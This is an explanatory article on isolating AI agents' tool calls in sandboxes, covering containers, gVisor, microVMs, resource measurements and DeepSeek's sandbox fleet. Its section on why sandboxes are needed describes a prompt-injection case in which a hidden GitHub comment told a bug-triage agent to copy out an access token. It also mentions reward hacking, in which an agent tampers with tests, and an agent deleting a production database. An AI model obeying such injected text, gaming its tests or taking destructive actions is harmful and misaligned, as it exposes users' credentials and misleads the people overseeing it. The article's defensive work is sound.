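# Sandboxed execution of AI agent tool calls on high-density CPU systems

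## What a tool-call sandbox is and why agents need one

A tool-call sandbox is an isolated environment, with its own files, processes and limits, in which an AI agent's commands run. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that generates text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools such as a shell, a file editor, a test runner or a web browser. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), usually in a separate service. The tools run on a computer with an ordinary processor (CPU), which a single agent leaves idle most of the time, so operators pack hundreds or thousands of sandboxes onto one server.

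Web browsers and cloud providers were using sandboxes to isolate strangers' code long before AI agents existed. With agents, a model writes the code moments before it runs, and one training job may need thousands of separate environments at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a system built for this. It describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and tests its agents.

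### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that a function misreads dates in February. The message goes first to the harness, the program that sends context to the model, receives its tool calls and runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model. The tool call is only text in a fixed format, with the name of a tool, a command, a folder to run it in and perhaps a time limit, and nothing runs until the harness executes it.

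The harness passes the command, such as one that runs the project's test suite, to the sandbox. In DSec, a central server forwards the request to a management program on the right machine, which passes it to a small proxy inside the sandbox. The proxy finds or opens a shell session for the command. The test runner reads the source files, perhaps launches a compiler or a database, prints which tests failed, and exits. The harness appends this output to the prompt and queries the model again. With the failing test in its context, the model may call a tool to open the date code, then one to edit it, then one to rerun the tests. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

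The sandbox is idle while the model writes its next step, but it must keep the agent's edited files, installed packages and any server the agent started for the next call. An idle sandbox therefore uses almost no processor time but still takes up memory and disk, and much of the engineering in these systems deals with that mismatch.

### The machinery underneath

The test run in the example was a process, a running program with its own memory. A process can reach the disk, the network card or another process's memory only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware and shares it among processes. To open a file or send data, a process makes a system call. The processor switches from the program's code to the kernel's, and the kernel checks that the process is allowed to do this, does it, and returns a result. A good first question about any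 sandbox is which kernel handles its system calls and what else that kernel controls.

Linux, the operating system under most of these platforms, has two features for separating processes that share a kernel. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the process list, file tree or network connections. A control group, or cgroup, limits how much processor time, memory and disk traffic the group can use. A container combines the two. It starts quickly and adds little overhead because it is only a group of processes with a restricted view, running on the server's own kernel. Because it shares that kernel, a flaw in how the kernel handles a single system call can expose the whole server.

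A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software, with its own kernel. A hypervisor uses special processor features to create virtual machines and keep them apart. The physical server and its operating system are called the host, and the virtual machine is called the guest. System calls inside the guest go to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Two designs aim to provide much of this protection with less overhead. A microVM, such as one run by Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with very few emulated devices. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles a sandbox's system calls itself and lets few of them reach the host.

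When many sandboxes share a server, the page cache and simultaneous multithreading (SMT) also matter. The page cache is memory where a kernel keeps file data it has already read, to avoid slow disk reads. On a laptop this doesn't leave programs short of memory, because the kernel drops cached data when they need the room. But every virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own page cache, so the same file can end up in memory many times. SMT runs two hardware threads on one physical core. The operating system sees two processors, but they share one set of arithmetic units and caches, so a busy program on one thread slows a program on the other.

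### Why the commands need a boundary

The most obvious reason agents need a sandbox is that nobody has read the code they run. Codex can ask its user to approve a command, which works for someone sitting at a laptop. But Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and in a training run there is no user to ask. Even without an attacker, some of those commands will be wrong. Huang and colleagues write that a platform must expect agents to corrupt file systems, exhaust resources and interfere with system components, and Red Hat, the enterprise Linux company, cites the deletion of a production database in nine seconds. Training adds a subtler problem, reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by tampering with the test instead of fixing the program.

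Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and only leaves the text where an agent will find it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an example from GitHub, the code-hosting site. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The raw text also held a comment that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer saw only the bug report. In the comment, the attacker announced an invented maintenance mode to the agent that sorts the project's bug reports and told it to use its shell to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might publish it.

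Such attacks are still rare in practice. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% and the other four resisted. Determined attackers succeed against more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. Every model failed to resist some attempts, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Newer models are harder to fool. In a comparison reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, but attackers can choose to try repeatedly, and the success rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0%.

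In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why training alone may never fully prevent prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that designers should assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model. Without those safeguards, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

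OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does harm in the wrong hands. A sandbox limits the sinks but not the sources, so a hostile bug report still reaches the model. But an attacker gains little from a shell command that can access only one project's files, holds no keys and cannot reach the internet.

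A sandbox also protects other work on the same server, since a process that breaks out of its sandbox (an escape) may read or alter any of it. On a commercial platform, that work belongs to different customers, or tenants. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) argues that hosts serving many tenants need a stronger boundary than a container with a shared kernel can offer. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines instead of directly on the host, even though a company training its own models has no rival tenants on the machine. A process can also harm other sandboxes without escaping, by using up memory or processor time they need.

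The threat model (the assumption about who might attack and how) is therefore that anything inside the sandbox may be hostile, whoever or whatever wrote it. The boundary must protect the host, the other sandboxes, any credentials, and outside services that the code could reach through egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox). In training, it must also protect the score. It cannot protect what the operator deliberately puts inside, such as the code the agent is there to edit, and it does not cover tools that run elsewhere. For example, Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

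### Training runs and user sessions

Reinforcement learning and evaluation both use these sandboxes. Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Huang and colleagues divide the cycle into a rollout, in which the model works on a task in its sandbox; a reward computation, which scores the attempt from signals such as passed tests; and an update of the model. Evaluation runs and scores tasks in the same way but uses the score only to measure the model. Both create sandboxes in large bursts because a batch of tasks starts together, and sandboxes that start slowly delay the rest. The tasks differ widely, and many need their own repository and software versions. Training jobs can also lose their GPUs to other work partway through, and the platform must then keep the sandboxes of unfinished rollouts so that the rollouts can resume.

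Serving users is a steadier workload than training. Sessions may last for hours, a person may be waiting for the first response, and the sandboxes belong to many tenants who don't trust one another. Users also connect their agents to real repositories and accounts, so a leaked credential does more harm than it would in a training task built from public code. A wrong test result is probably worse in training, because the model learns from the incorrect reward, whereas a user can look at an odd failure and run the test again.

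### What goes inside

Red Hat studied more than twenty sandboxing products and sorted them by whether they enclose the whole agent, the agent's tools, or only single pieces of generated code.

Putting the whole agent in one sandbox, including its harness, tools and files, is the simplest approach to reason about. An existing coding agent runs unmodified, and everything it launches locally stays inside the sandbox. Red Hat recommends this approach for developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the surrounding machine holds real credentials. The hosted agents that Wu and colleagues study also work this way, with one microVM per agent. However, the harness takes up memory in every sandbox, even while it waits for the model.

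Anthropic, which makes Claude, started with that arrangement and abandoned it for its hosted agents. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a single container that held the harness, the session log and the working files. This made file edits easy and left no interfaces to design. But when a container failed, the session was lost. Access tokens were in the same container as untrusted code, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Every session also had to wait for a container, even if it never ran a command. The engineers moved the harness and the log out, leaving only the tools in the sandbox. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container fails, the model receives a failed tool call and can have a new container built. Edits that existed only in the failed container are presumably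 lost.

Sandboxing individual pieces of code requires the least change to an existing system. The agent keeps running where it was, with all its access, and sends only generated code to a sandbox. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes a version in which an agent running in a container can launch a new sandbox for one command and delete it afterwards. By default, the command receives none of the container's environment variables or secrets and has no outbound network access. However, it can read the container's files, so it could apparently read a key stored in an ordinary file.

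Red Hat regards this arrangement as a starting point because it leaves the agent process exposed, and tells companies with production systems to move on from it. Red Hat sells the platform they would move to, but the objection is sound. Even when the tools are sandboxed, if the harness outside can still send email, an injected instruction can misuse the agent's email account without passing through the sandbox.

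A system can also combine these categories. DeepSeek's training code controls its sandboxes from trusted GPU servers, using the only network path the company permits between the servers and the sandboxes. But a DSec sandbox can also include a coding harness.

### What designers trade

Engineers compare sandbox designs on five properties. Density is the number of live sandboxes on one server, and it largely sets the cost of each. Start latency is the time from asking for a sandbox to running the first command in it. Creation rate is the number of sandboxes a platform can start per second. It can be low even when start latency is short, because a sandbox that starts quickly alone may start slowly when thousands of others are fetching their files from the same storage. Strength of isolation has no agreed unit, so people judge it by how much code an attacker would have to defeat and what the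 attacker could then reach. Tool-call fidelity is how closely a tool call's result and running time match those of a run on an uncontended machine with the configured resources.

Improving a sandbox system's isolation, start latency, density or runtime performance usually worsens at least one of the others. Giving each sandbox its own kernel strengthens isolation, but booting the kernel adds start latency and its memory use lowers density. Creating sandboxes in advance shortens the wait for one but uses memory while they are idle. Creating many sandboxes at once takes CPU time and disk bandwidth from those already running.

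Density and fidelity conflict most directly. Because sandboxes idle so much, operators overcommit the server by admitting sandboxes whose combined resource limits exceed its capacity. This works until too many sandboxes are busy at once. Then a test that normally finishes in time exceeds its time limit, and the harness records a failure even though the code was correct. Isolation can also reduce fidelity. A user-space kernel may handle system calls more slowly than Linux or slightly differently, and a blocked network makes a package installation fail that would have worked on a developer's machine.

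DeepSeek's DSec offers four kinds of sandbox with different trade-offs, and the caller has to choose among them. Reusable containers are for short tasks that keep no state, ordinary containers for most software work, microVMs for work where security matters more, and full virtual machines for tasks that need a complete operating system such as Android.

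## How much CPU and memory tool calls use

A server running agent sandboxes usually runs out of memory or processor time first, and published measurements differ on which. Some of the difference arises because the studies ran different tools on servers with different amounts of memory per core. Much of the rest depends on whether operators reserve resources for a sandbox's busiest second or its average one.

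### One coding agent, measured closely

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recorded CPU and memory use once a second while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. Each task ran in its own container, with no resource limits, on one machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. Claude Code used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local GPU, for 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed over the internet, for 33 of the same tasks.

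The models' reasoning took 40–45% of the time from start to finish. The other 55–60% went to starting the container and the harness (31–48%) and to tool calls (13–24%). The start-up share reflects this set-up more than agents in general, because most of it was Podman, the program running the containers, reassigning file ownership in multi-gigabyte images. On a platform that avoids that step, the 55–60% total would be much smaller.

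Excluding start-up time, tool calls took an average of 20% of each task's time with Haiku and 35% with GLM, and between 0% and 86% in individual tasks. Other groups found similar averages. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov et al., 2026) measured 13–48% across three open-source harnesses and several sets of tasks, and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) found 39% for coding.

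Zheng and colleagues' sandboxes used an average of 13.2% of one core over a whole task with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. The harness ran inside the container and used about 185 MB of memory throughout. Tool calls raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and memory use fell again when the command ended. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time, but 98.5% of memory bursts above 300 MB occurred during them. The largest burst came from work on pydicom, a medical imaging library, where memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. That ratio was the highest in the set and is not typical.

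The size of a burst depends on the command. A Git operation added 13.5 MB of memory on average. With Haiku, one test run in twenty added more than 518 MB. Burst size is also hard to predict. Three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. In most tasks the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row, and memory from earlier runs sometimes remained in use, up to 502 MB. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a controller that sets limits for each tool call instead of for the whole container.

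The study covers only one harness and one benchmark, which the paper lists as limitations. The harness matters because agent frameworks run different commands. In *AgentLens* (2026), Python accounts for 55% of tool calls in SmoLAgents, while grep, cat and find make up about two thirds in SWE-agent. These file-searching and file-reading commands need far less memory than a test suite. The study also sampled usage once per second, so it may have missed the highest peaks of bursts that last only a second or two.

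### Why memory runs out first, or doesn't

Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not CPU, limits how many of these sandboxes a machine can hold. At a peak of 2–4 GB each, 32–64 sandboxes fill 128 GB. At Haiku's average of 0.132 cores each, 64 sandboxes would use 8.4 of the 24 cores, or 35%, consistent with the researchers' report that CPU use stays below 36%.

As Choi and colleagues point out, the figure of 64 sandboxes is an estimate from tasks measured one at a time, not from running 64 together. It also counts memory at its peak and CPU at its average, although by Zheng and colleagues' own count peak memory demand occurs less than 2% of the time. If both are counted at their averages, CPU runs out before memory. At the pydicom task's average of 264 MB, 128 GB would hold about 480 sandboxes, but at 0.132 cores each the CPU would support only about 180.

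A cautious operator reserves memory close to peak use and CPU close to average use, because memory is harder to reallocate and running out of it does more damage. CPU time can move from one sandbox to another within milliseconds, and a shortage only makes everything slower. Memory holds a sandbox's state between calls, so the operator can't give it to another sandbox without first copying that state elsewhere. If memory runs out completely, the kernel kills a process. Zheng and colleagues note that killing an agent's container can destroy minutes of accumulated work, and that the agent may take an entirely different path when it restarts.

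A server with M gigabytes of memory and C cores can hold the smaller of M/m and C/c sandboxes if the operator reserves m gigabytes and c cores for each. Memory runs out first when m/c is larger than M/C. Zheng and colleagues' machine has 5.3 GB per core. A Haiku sandbox needs 15–30 GB for each core it uses if the operator reserves peak memory, and about 2 GB if the operator reserves the average. Real platforms fall in between, and techniques for reclaiming memory from idle sandboxes mostly move them towards the lower figure.

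### Tools that need more CPU, and tools that need very little

A coding agent that mostly reads files and runs short tests leaves the CPU idle, but other agents don't. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) measured five agents on two computers, one with a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other with a 72-core Nvidia processor and a faster H200 GPU.

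For an agent that answers questions by searching 115 GB of text, the search took 81–83% of the response time on the Intel machine and up to 89% on the other. For a chemistry agent that computes the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, the computation took 85% and 88%. For a mathematics agent that sends its calculations to an online calculator, the model took 88% and 77%.

Their coding agent spent 25% and 38% of its time running commands on two benchmarks on the Intel machine, and up to 65% on the machine with the faster GPU, because the model finished its turns sooner. A faster model leaves less idle time between tool calls, so fewer sandboxes can share a core. Choi and colleagues saw the same effect when they replayed recorded runs with different model response times. Faster responses made more tool calls overlap, and extra cores helped only when the agent was waiting for a tool.

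Raj and colleagues also raised the number of simultaneous tasks from 64 to 128, or from about one to about two per core on their machines. The coding agent's average command took 1.53 times as long on the Intel processor and 1.94 times as long on the Nvidia one, while the model's responses slowed by only 18% and 6%. They recommend capping CPU-heavy work at one to two tasks per core.

That is far lower than DeepSeek's density, calculated below as more than twelve sandboxes per core. High density was harder to reach in this experiment because all the tasks in a batch started together, so their tool calls tended to coincide, and because the models were small (32 billion parameters at most) and ran locally, which shortened the waits between tool calls. But the tools ran as ordinary processes without sandboxes, which made high density easier to reach.

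Besides memory and CPU, disks and outside services can also slow agents down. Choi and colleagues sent up to six requests per second to agents on a server with 24 virtual processors. The CPU became the bottleneck for tools that compute locally, but the disk was the bottleneck for coding tasks that write many files. Web search agents barely used the server. They spent about half their time waiting for outside websites and search services, and only 10.5% on local tools.

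The heaviest sandboxes in these studies belong to agents that measure the speed of programs. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AlgoTune, a benchmark in which an agent rewrites numerical programs to make them faster and times each version. Every AlgoTune sandbox gets 8 cores and 16 GB of memory. Tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line jobs, get 2–16 cores and 4–16 GB, and those from Terminal-Bench Science, which involve data analysis and simulation, get 1–4 cores and 2–16 GB. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AlgoTune sandbox's peak CPU use was 25 times its average, compared with 4–16 times for the other combinations of model and benchmark.

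Li and colleagues gave the sandboxes 56 cores and 112 GB of one server's memory. That is only 2 GB per core, but the CPU still filled up before memory on the science tasks. When they reserved every sandbox's full allocation, CPU use averaged 23% over six hours and memory use never passed a fifth of the total. When they admitted sandboxes until measured use reached 80%, the CPU stayed at 100% for an hour while memory use climbed and some memory spilled to disk. Their scheduler, which delays tool calls until the server has room, kept CPU use below 80% and memory use below 60%.

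*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox about as light as a useful one can be, a plain Linux container with Python, a shell and a file editor. Models used it for tasks involving mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. Each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and running commands took less than 4% of the total time.

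By their calculation, 512 of these sandboxes would need 100 GB, or 5% of the memory in a 2 TB server, even if all peaked at once. Reserving enough for the peak then takes so little of the server's memory that the difference between peak and average use hardly matters. The harness appears to run outside the container, which would explain why idle memory use is so far below Claude Code's 185 MB.

### DeepSeek's production fleet

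Sandboxes wait much more in production than in benchmarks, which keep an agent working until its task is done. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, and reports that sessions spend far more time idle, while still holding their state, than executing. Park and colleagues found the same pattern of long idle periods and short bursts in 100 agent sandboxes sampled once a minute over an eight-hour day at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

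The largest published sample is DeepSeek's. In one week in early 2026, Huang and colleagues measured containers and microVMs, which make up most of the company's sandboxes. About 90% of them used no more than 5% of their requested CPU, averaged over their lifetimes. That percentage depends on how much CPU the caller requested as well as on idle time. An example request in the report is for 4 cores and 4 GB of memory. Five percent of 4 cores is a fifth of a core, which is more than Claude Code averaged in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

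The median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs. One sandbox in a hundred lasted more than three hours. A typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes in a burst, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short time. On one server over one day, the number of live sandboxes peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Huang and colleagues have seen other production servers run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

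One unit of the platform has nearly 160 servers, with a total of 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory. It creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and about 380,000 exist at once at peak.

**Sandboxes per core.** With 380,000 sandboxes, 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory, there are about 12.7 sandboxes per core and 0.66 GB of memory per sandbox. If every sandbox had requested the 4 cores and 4 GB in the example request, they would total about fifty times the available cores but only six times the available memory. CPU is much easier to overcommit than memory, for the reasons given above.

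Neither resource has much to spare at that point. Each sandbox has 0.079 of a core. Zheng and colleagues' GLM tasks averaged 0.076 and their Haiku tasks 0.132, so 380,000 sandboxes using as much CPU as the Haiku tasks would need about 50,000 cores. The comparison is rough because the cores were of a different kind, but it suggests that many of DeepSeek's sandboxes do less than a coding agent in steady work. Each sandbox's 0.66 GB of memory is more than three times Claude Code's idle baseline but well short of the 2–4 GB that a heavy test run can need. The densities may be slightly overstated, because DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines once the company's own servers pass 80% use, and the peak of 380,000 may include some of those.

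**Sandboxes alive on average.** By Little's law, the average number of live sandboxes equals the average rate at which they start multiplied by their average lifetime. Three million sandboxes a day is about 35 per second. Using the containers' median lifetime of 17.4 minutes (1,044 seconds) gives about 36,000 live sandboxes on average, roughly a tenth of the observed peak.

Part of the gap arises because the law uses the mean lifetime, which is longer than the median when a few sandboxes last for hours. Huang and colleagues don't report the mean, but we can estimate it roughly. Durations like these often follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. A lognormal distribution with a median of 17.4 minutes and 1% of values above three hours has a mean of about 29 minutes. That raises the average to about 60,000 live sandboxes, still only a sixth of the 380,000 peak.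 For lifetimes alone to explain the peak, the mean would have to be about three hours, which only 1% of sandboxes exceed.

Bursts must explain most of the rest. At its busiest, the unit creates more than 5,000 sandboxes per second, over 140 times the daily average rate. Twelve overlapping jobs of 32,000 sandboxes each would be enough to produce this peak. Buying enough servers for the peak would leave most of them idle for much of the day, but buying only for the average load would leave too few whenever several large training jobs coincided. DeepSeek compromises by sending some of the overflow to cloud machines. In one unit, 200 of these machines handle about 30% of the overflow at peak times.

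### The sandbox's share of an agent's cost

Whether CPU and memory use is worth optimising depends on how much sandboxes cost compared with the model. Li and colleagues estimated this by running Terminal-Bench 4.0, excluding tasks that need a GPU, with three OpenAI models at maximum reasoning effort. CPU and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

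The range comes mainly from model prices. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. For every dollar spent on the model, the sandboxes cost about 20 cents with Sol and $2.88 with Luna.

Model prices are also falling, while the price of renting CPUs is not. Li and colleagues compared the cheapest models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for models released in November 2025 to $0.11 for those released in July 2026, while Amazon's rates for CPU and memory stayed flat. The two models aren't directly comparable, since the $4.50 model scored 74% and the $0.11 model barely passed 50%, but the price fell for stronger models too. The same price table lists GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, which scored 84% at $0.12.

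The shares also depend on the tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives each sandbox up to 16 cores, and the small containers that Cheng and colleagues used would cost far less. The estimate probably also includes the price of each sandbox's full allocation for the whole task, which is what a customer renting fixed machines would pay. If an operator ran five sandboxes in the space of one at no extra cost, Luna's sandbox share would fall from 74.2% to about 37%. DeepSeek's fleet runs far more sandboxes per core than that, so the sandbox share of its costs is probably well below what these list prices suggest.

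## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines as boundaries

The type of boundary around sandboxes partly determines how many fit on a server, and therefore what each one costs. The designs differ most clearly in how they handle system calls. In the earlier example, the agent's test runner has to open the file that holds the date tests before it can run them. A large test suite opens thousands of files, and each request takes a different path depending on the kind of boundary.

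### Opening a file in a container

The test runner makes the `openat` system call, passing the file's path, and the processor switches to the host's kernel. The kernel first runs the container's system-call filter, a short program that the container software installed when it started the container. The filter checks the call's number and simple arguments, then allows or refuses the call. It can't tell which file the program is trying to open, because it receives only the memory address of the path.

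The kernel then looks for the file. Greptile's *Sandboxing agents at the kernel level*, an engineering post by an AI code review company, traces the code that does this. One function walks the path a directory at a time, checking that each directory exists and that the process may pass through it. A later function checks permission on the file itself. The container's namespace gives it its own root directory, from which the walk can't reach the server's other files. The cgroup counts the page cache holding the file's data toward the container's memory use. If every check passes, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the program then uses to read the file.

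All of this code belongs to the host's kernel. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw in any part the filter leaves open, and operators can't close off much without breaking programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224, along with 52 variants of the catch-all call `ioctl`. Blocking rarely used calls still removes some of the riskiest ones, since research cited in the paper found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

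Software fails in a container if it depends on a blocked system call, has to load its own kernel module, or needs an operating system other than Linux. All other software runs at close to full speed.

Some designers use a lighter approach and confine an ordinary process with the kernel's own access rules. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too heavyweight for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. It aims to start a sandbox in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Malicious code in the sandbox can still attack the host's kernel directly.

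### Opening a file in gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, handles system calls in a program named the Sentry, written in Go, a language that rules out most memory-corruption bugs. When the test runner calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry answers it. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, introduced the interception method that gVisor now recommends for most uses, which needs no virtualisation hardware. The Sentry walks the path through its own record of the file tree and checks permissions, as Linux would.

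To open a file on the host's disk, the Sentry originally had to ask a separate process, the Gofer. gVisor's developers chose this design because they assume that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so it must not hold credentials for Google's internal storage (gVisor, 2023). But every request to the Gofer required a slow round trip. Since 2023, a feature named directfs has let the Sentry open files itself by default. According to gVisor's documentation, the Gofer still owns the container's files and passes descriptors for them to the Sentry. The Sentry's own file tree is empty, so it can reach the host's files only through those descriptors.

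Directfs trades a little security for speed by letting the Sentry make the host's own `openat` call, under severe restrictions. Dangerzone, a tool that turns suspicious documents into safe copies, disabled directfs in 2024. According to the developer's note in Dangerzone's *Commit graph*, the tool doesn't need fast file access, and it is better to guarantee that the conversion process opens no files.

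To reach the host, an attacker has to take over gVisor's Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry may make. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below a full virtual machine because it relies on the host's operating system. Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel, so the difference is one of degree.

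gVisor gives up some compatibility because the Sentry imitates Linux and gets some details wrong. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports how often this matters at Tencent, a Chinese internet company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers ran 74,379 benchmark tasks both in gVisor and in plain containers. In plain containers, 86.78% of the tasks passed. In gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed the faults they found.

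Some of those faults were gaps, such as a file-copying system call that gVisor lacked and missing system information files that some programs expect. Others were subtle, such as a system call that altered a field it should have left alone. This made the server process of tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a core in every agent's container, compared with almost nothing in a plain container. Other failures came from races in certain build scripts themselves, where the result depends on which of two steps finishes first. Slower system calls under gVisor made the wrong order more common.

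Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness, and their overall figures mostly support that. gVisor can't be more faithful to Linux than Linux is, so its small lead over plain containers must come from tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. That lead was three percentage points on Multi-SWE-bench, and noise of that size could hide real faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, which exercises command-line tools, the repaired gVisor still failed two of the 89 tasks that plain containers passed.

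### Opening a file in a microVM

A Firecracker sandbox has its own Linux kernel, so the test runner's `openat` call never reaches the host. The guest kernel walks the path, checks permissions and returns a file descriptor. If the directory information is already in the guest's page cache, the host is not involved.

When the guest's kernel has to read its disk, which is a file or storage volume on the host, it places a request for numbered blocks in a shared-memory queue and signals the virtual disk. The signal causes a VM exit, in which the processor leaves the guest and returns to KVM, the hypervisor in the host's Linux kernel. The Firecracker process then reads the blocks from the host's storage and copies them into the guest's memory. Firecracker receives only block numbers, not file names.

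Agache and colleagues chose this design for security. File systems are large and complex, and giving the guest only blocks keeps it away from the host's file-system code. Kata Containers, which also runs each container in its own light virtual machine, can instead pass file operations to the host through an interface named virtio-fs. When the guest asks to open a file, a helper program on the host opens the real one. This makes it easier to share files with the guest but exposes more of the host.

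To escape the virtual machine, an attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel needs a flaw in KVM, which has about 120,000 lines of code, or in Firecracker's emulated devices. The virtual disk is about 1,400 lines of Rust, a language that, like Go, prevents most memory-corruption bugs. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is still confined by another sandbox. A program called the jailer starts Firecracker with almost no files, its own namespaces, and a filter that allows only 24 system calls and 30 `ioctl` variants.

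The only software Agache and colleagues found that failed in a microVM had particular hardware needs. The 2020 version could not boot Windows without significant changes, and it had no USB, sound or video devices. Agents can run Docker inside a microVM, though Huang and colleagues had to mount a separate disk for it because Docker's storage driver doesn't work on top of the layered file system they use elsewhere.

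### Opening a file in a full virtual machine

In a full virtual machine, such as one run by QEMU, a file open takes much the same route as in a microVM, but the hypervisor's software imitates more of a computer. QEMU supplies firmware, graphics, sound and old hardware that few programs use. This lets it run Windows, Android and graphical desktops, but it also gives an attacker in the guest far more code to probe. Agache and colleagues compared QEMU with a microVM hypervisor in 2020.

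| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 50,000 | over 1.4 million |
| Emulated devices | network, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller | more than 40 |
| Memory used per VM, beyond the guest's own | about 3 MB | about 131 MB |
| Network traffic into the VM, one stream | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s |

QEMU had faster networking and better disk code than the smaller program. The server itself reached 44 Gb/s on the same network test.

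### Opening a file in a language runtime

WebAssembly runtimes and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, compile the program themselves and give it no means of making a system call. To open a file, the program has to call a function that the runtime supplies, and the runtime opens the file if its rules allow. If the operator leaves that function out, the program cannot access files.

When a language runtime provides the isolation, attackers target the runtime and its compiler. If one process holds several customers' programs, side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which infer memory contents from how long operations take, are also a risk. Starting such a sandbox needs no new kernel or process, and Cloudflare runs customers' JavaScript this way on its Workers platform. Agache and colleagues ruled out this approach for Lambda, Amazon's service for running short functions, because Lambda's customers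 upload arbitrary Linux programs. Coding agents have the same problem, since shells, compilers and most test suites are ordinary Linux programs that a language runtime can't run unless someone has ported them.

### What the boundaries cost

The isolation boundary often accounts for only a small part of start latency. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image was not yet on the server and measured 17.4 seconds before a script with three large Python packages was ready to run. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds. Firecracker boots a microVM in less than 125 milliseconds, which would add under 1% to the total.

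The guest's kernel affects boot time more than the choice of hypervisor. With the same stripped-down kernel, a preconfigured Firecracker process booted a guest in about half of QEMU's time. Replacing that kernel with the standard Ubuntu one added 900 milliseconds, partly because Ubuntu's kernel waits for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start time it measured to Docker. The boundary's share of the time matters only when the files are already in place and the task is short, which is the case *Sandlock* addresses.

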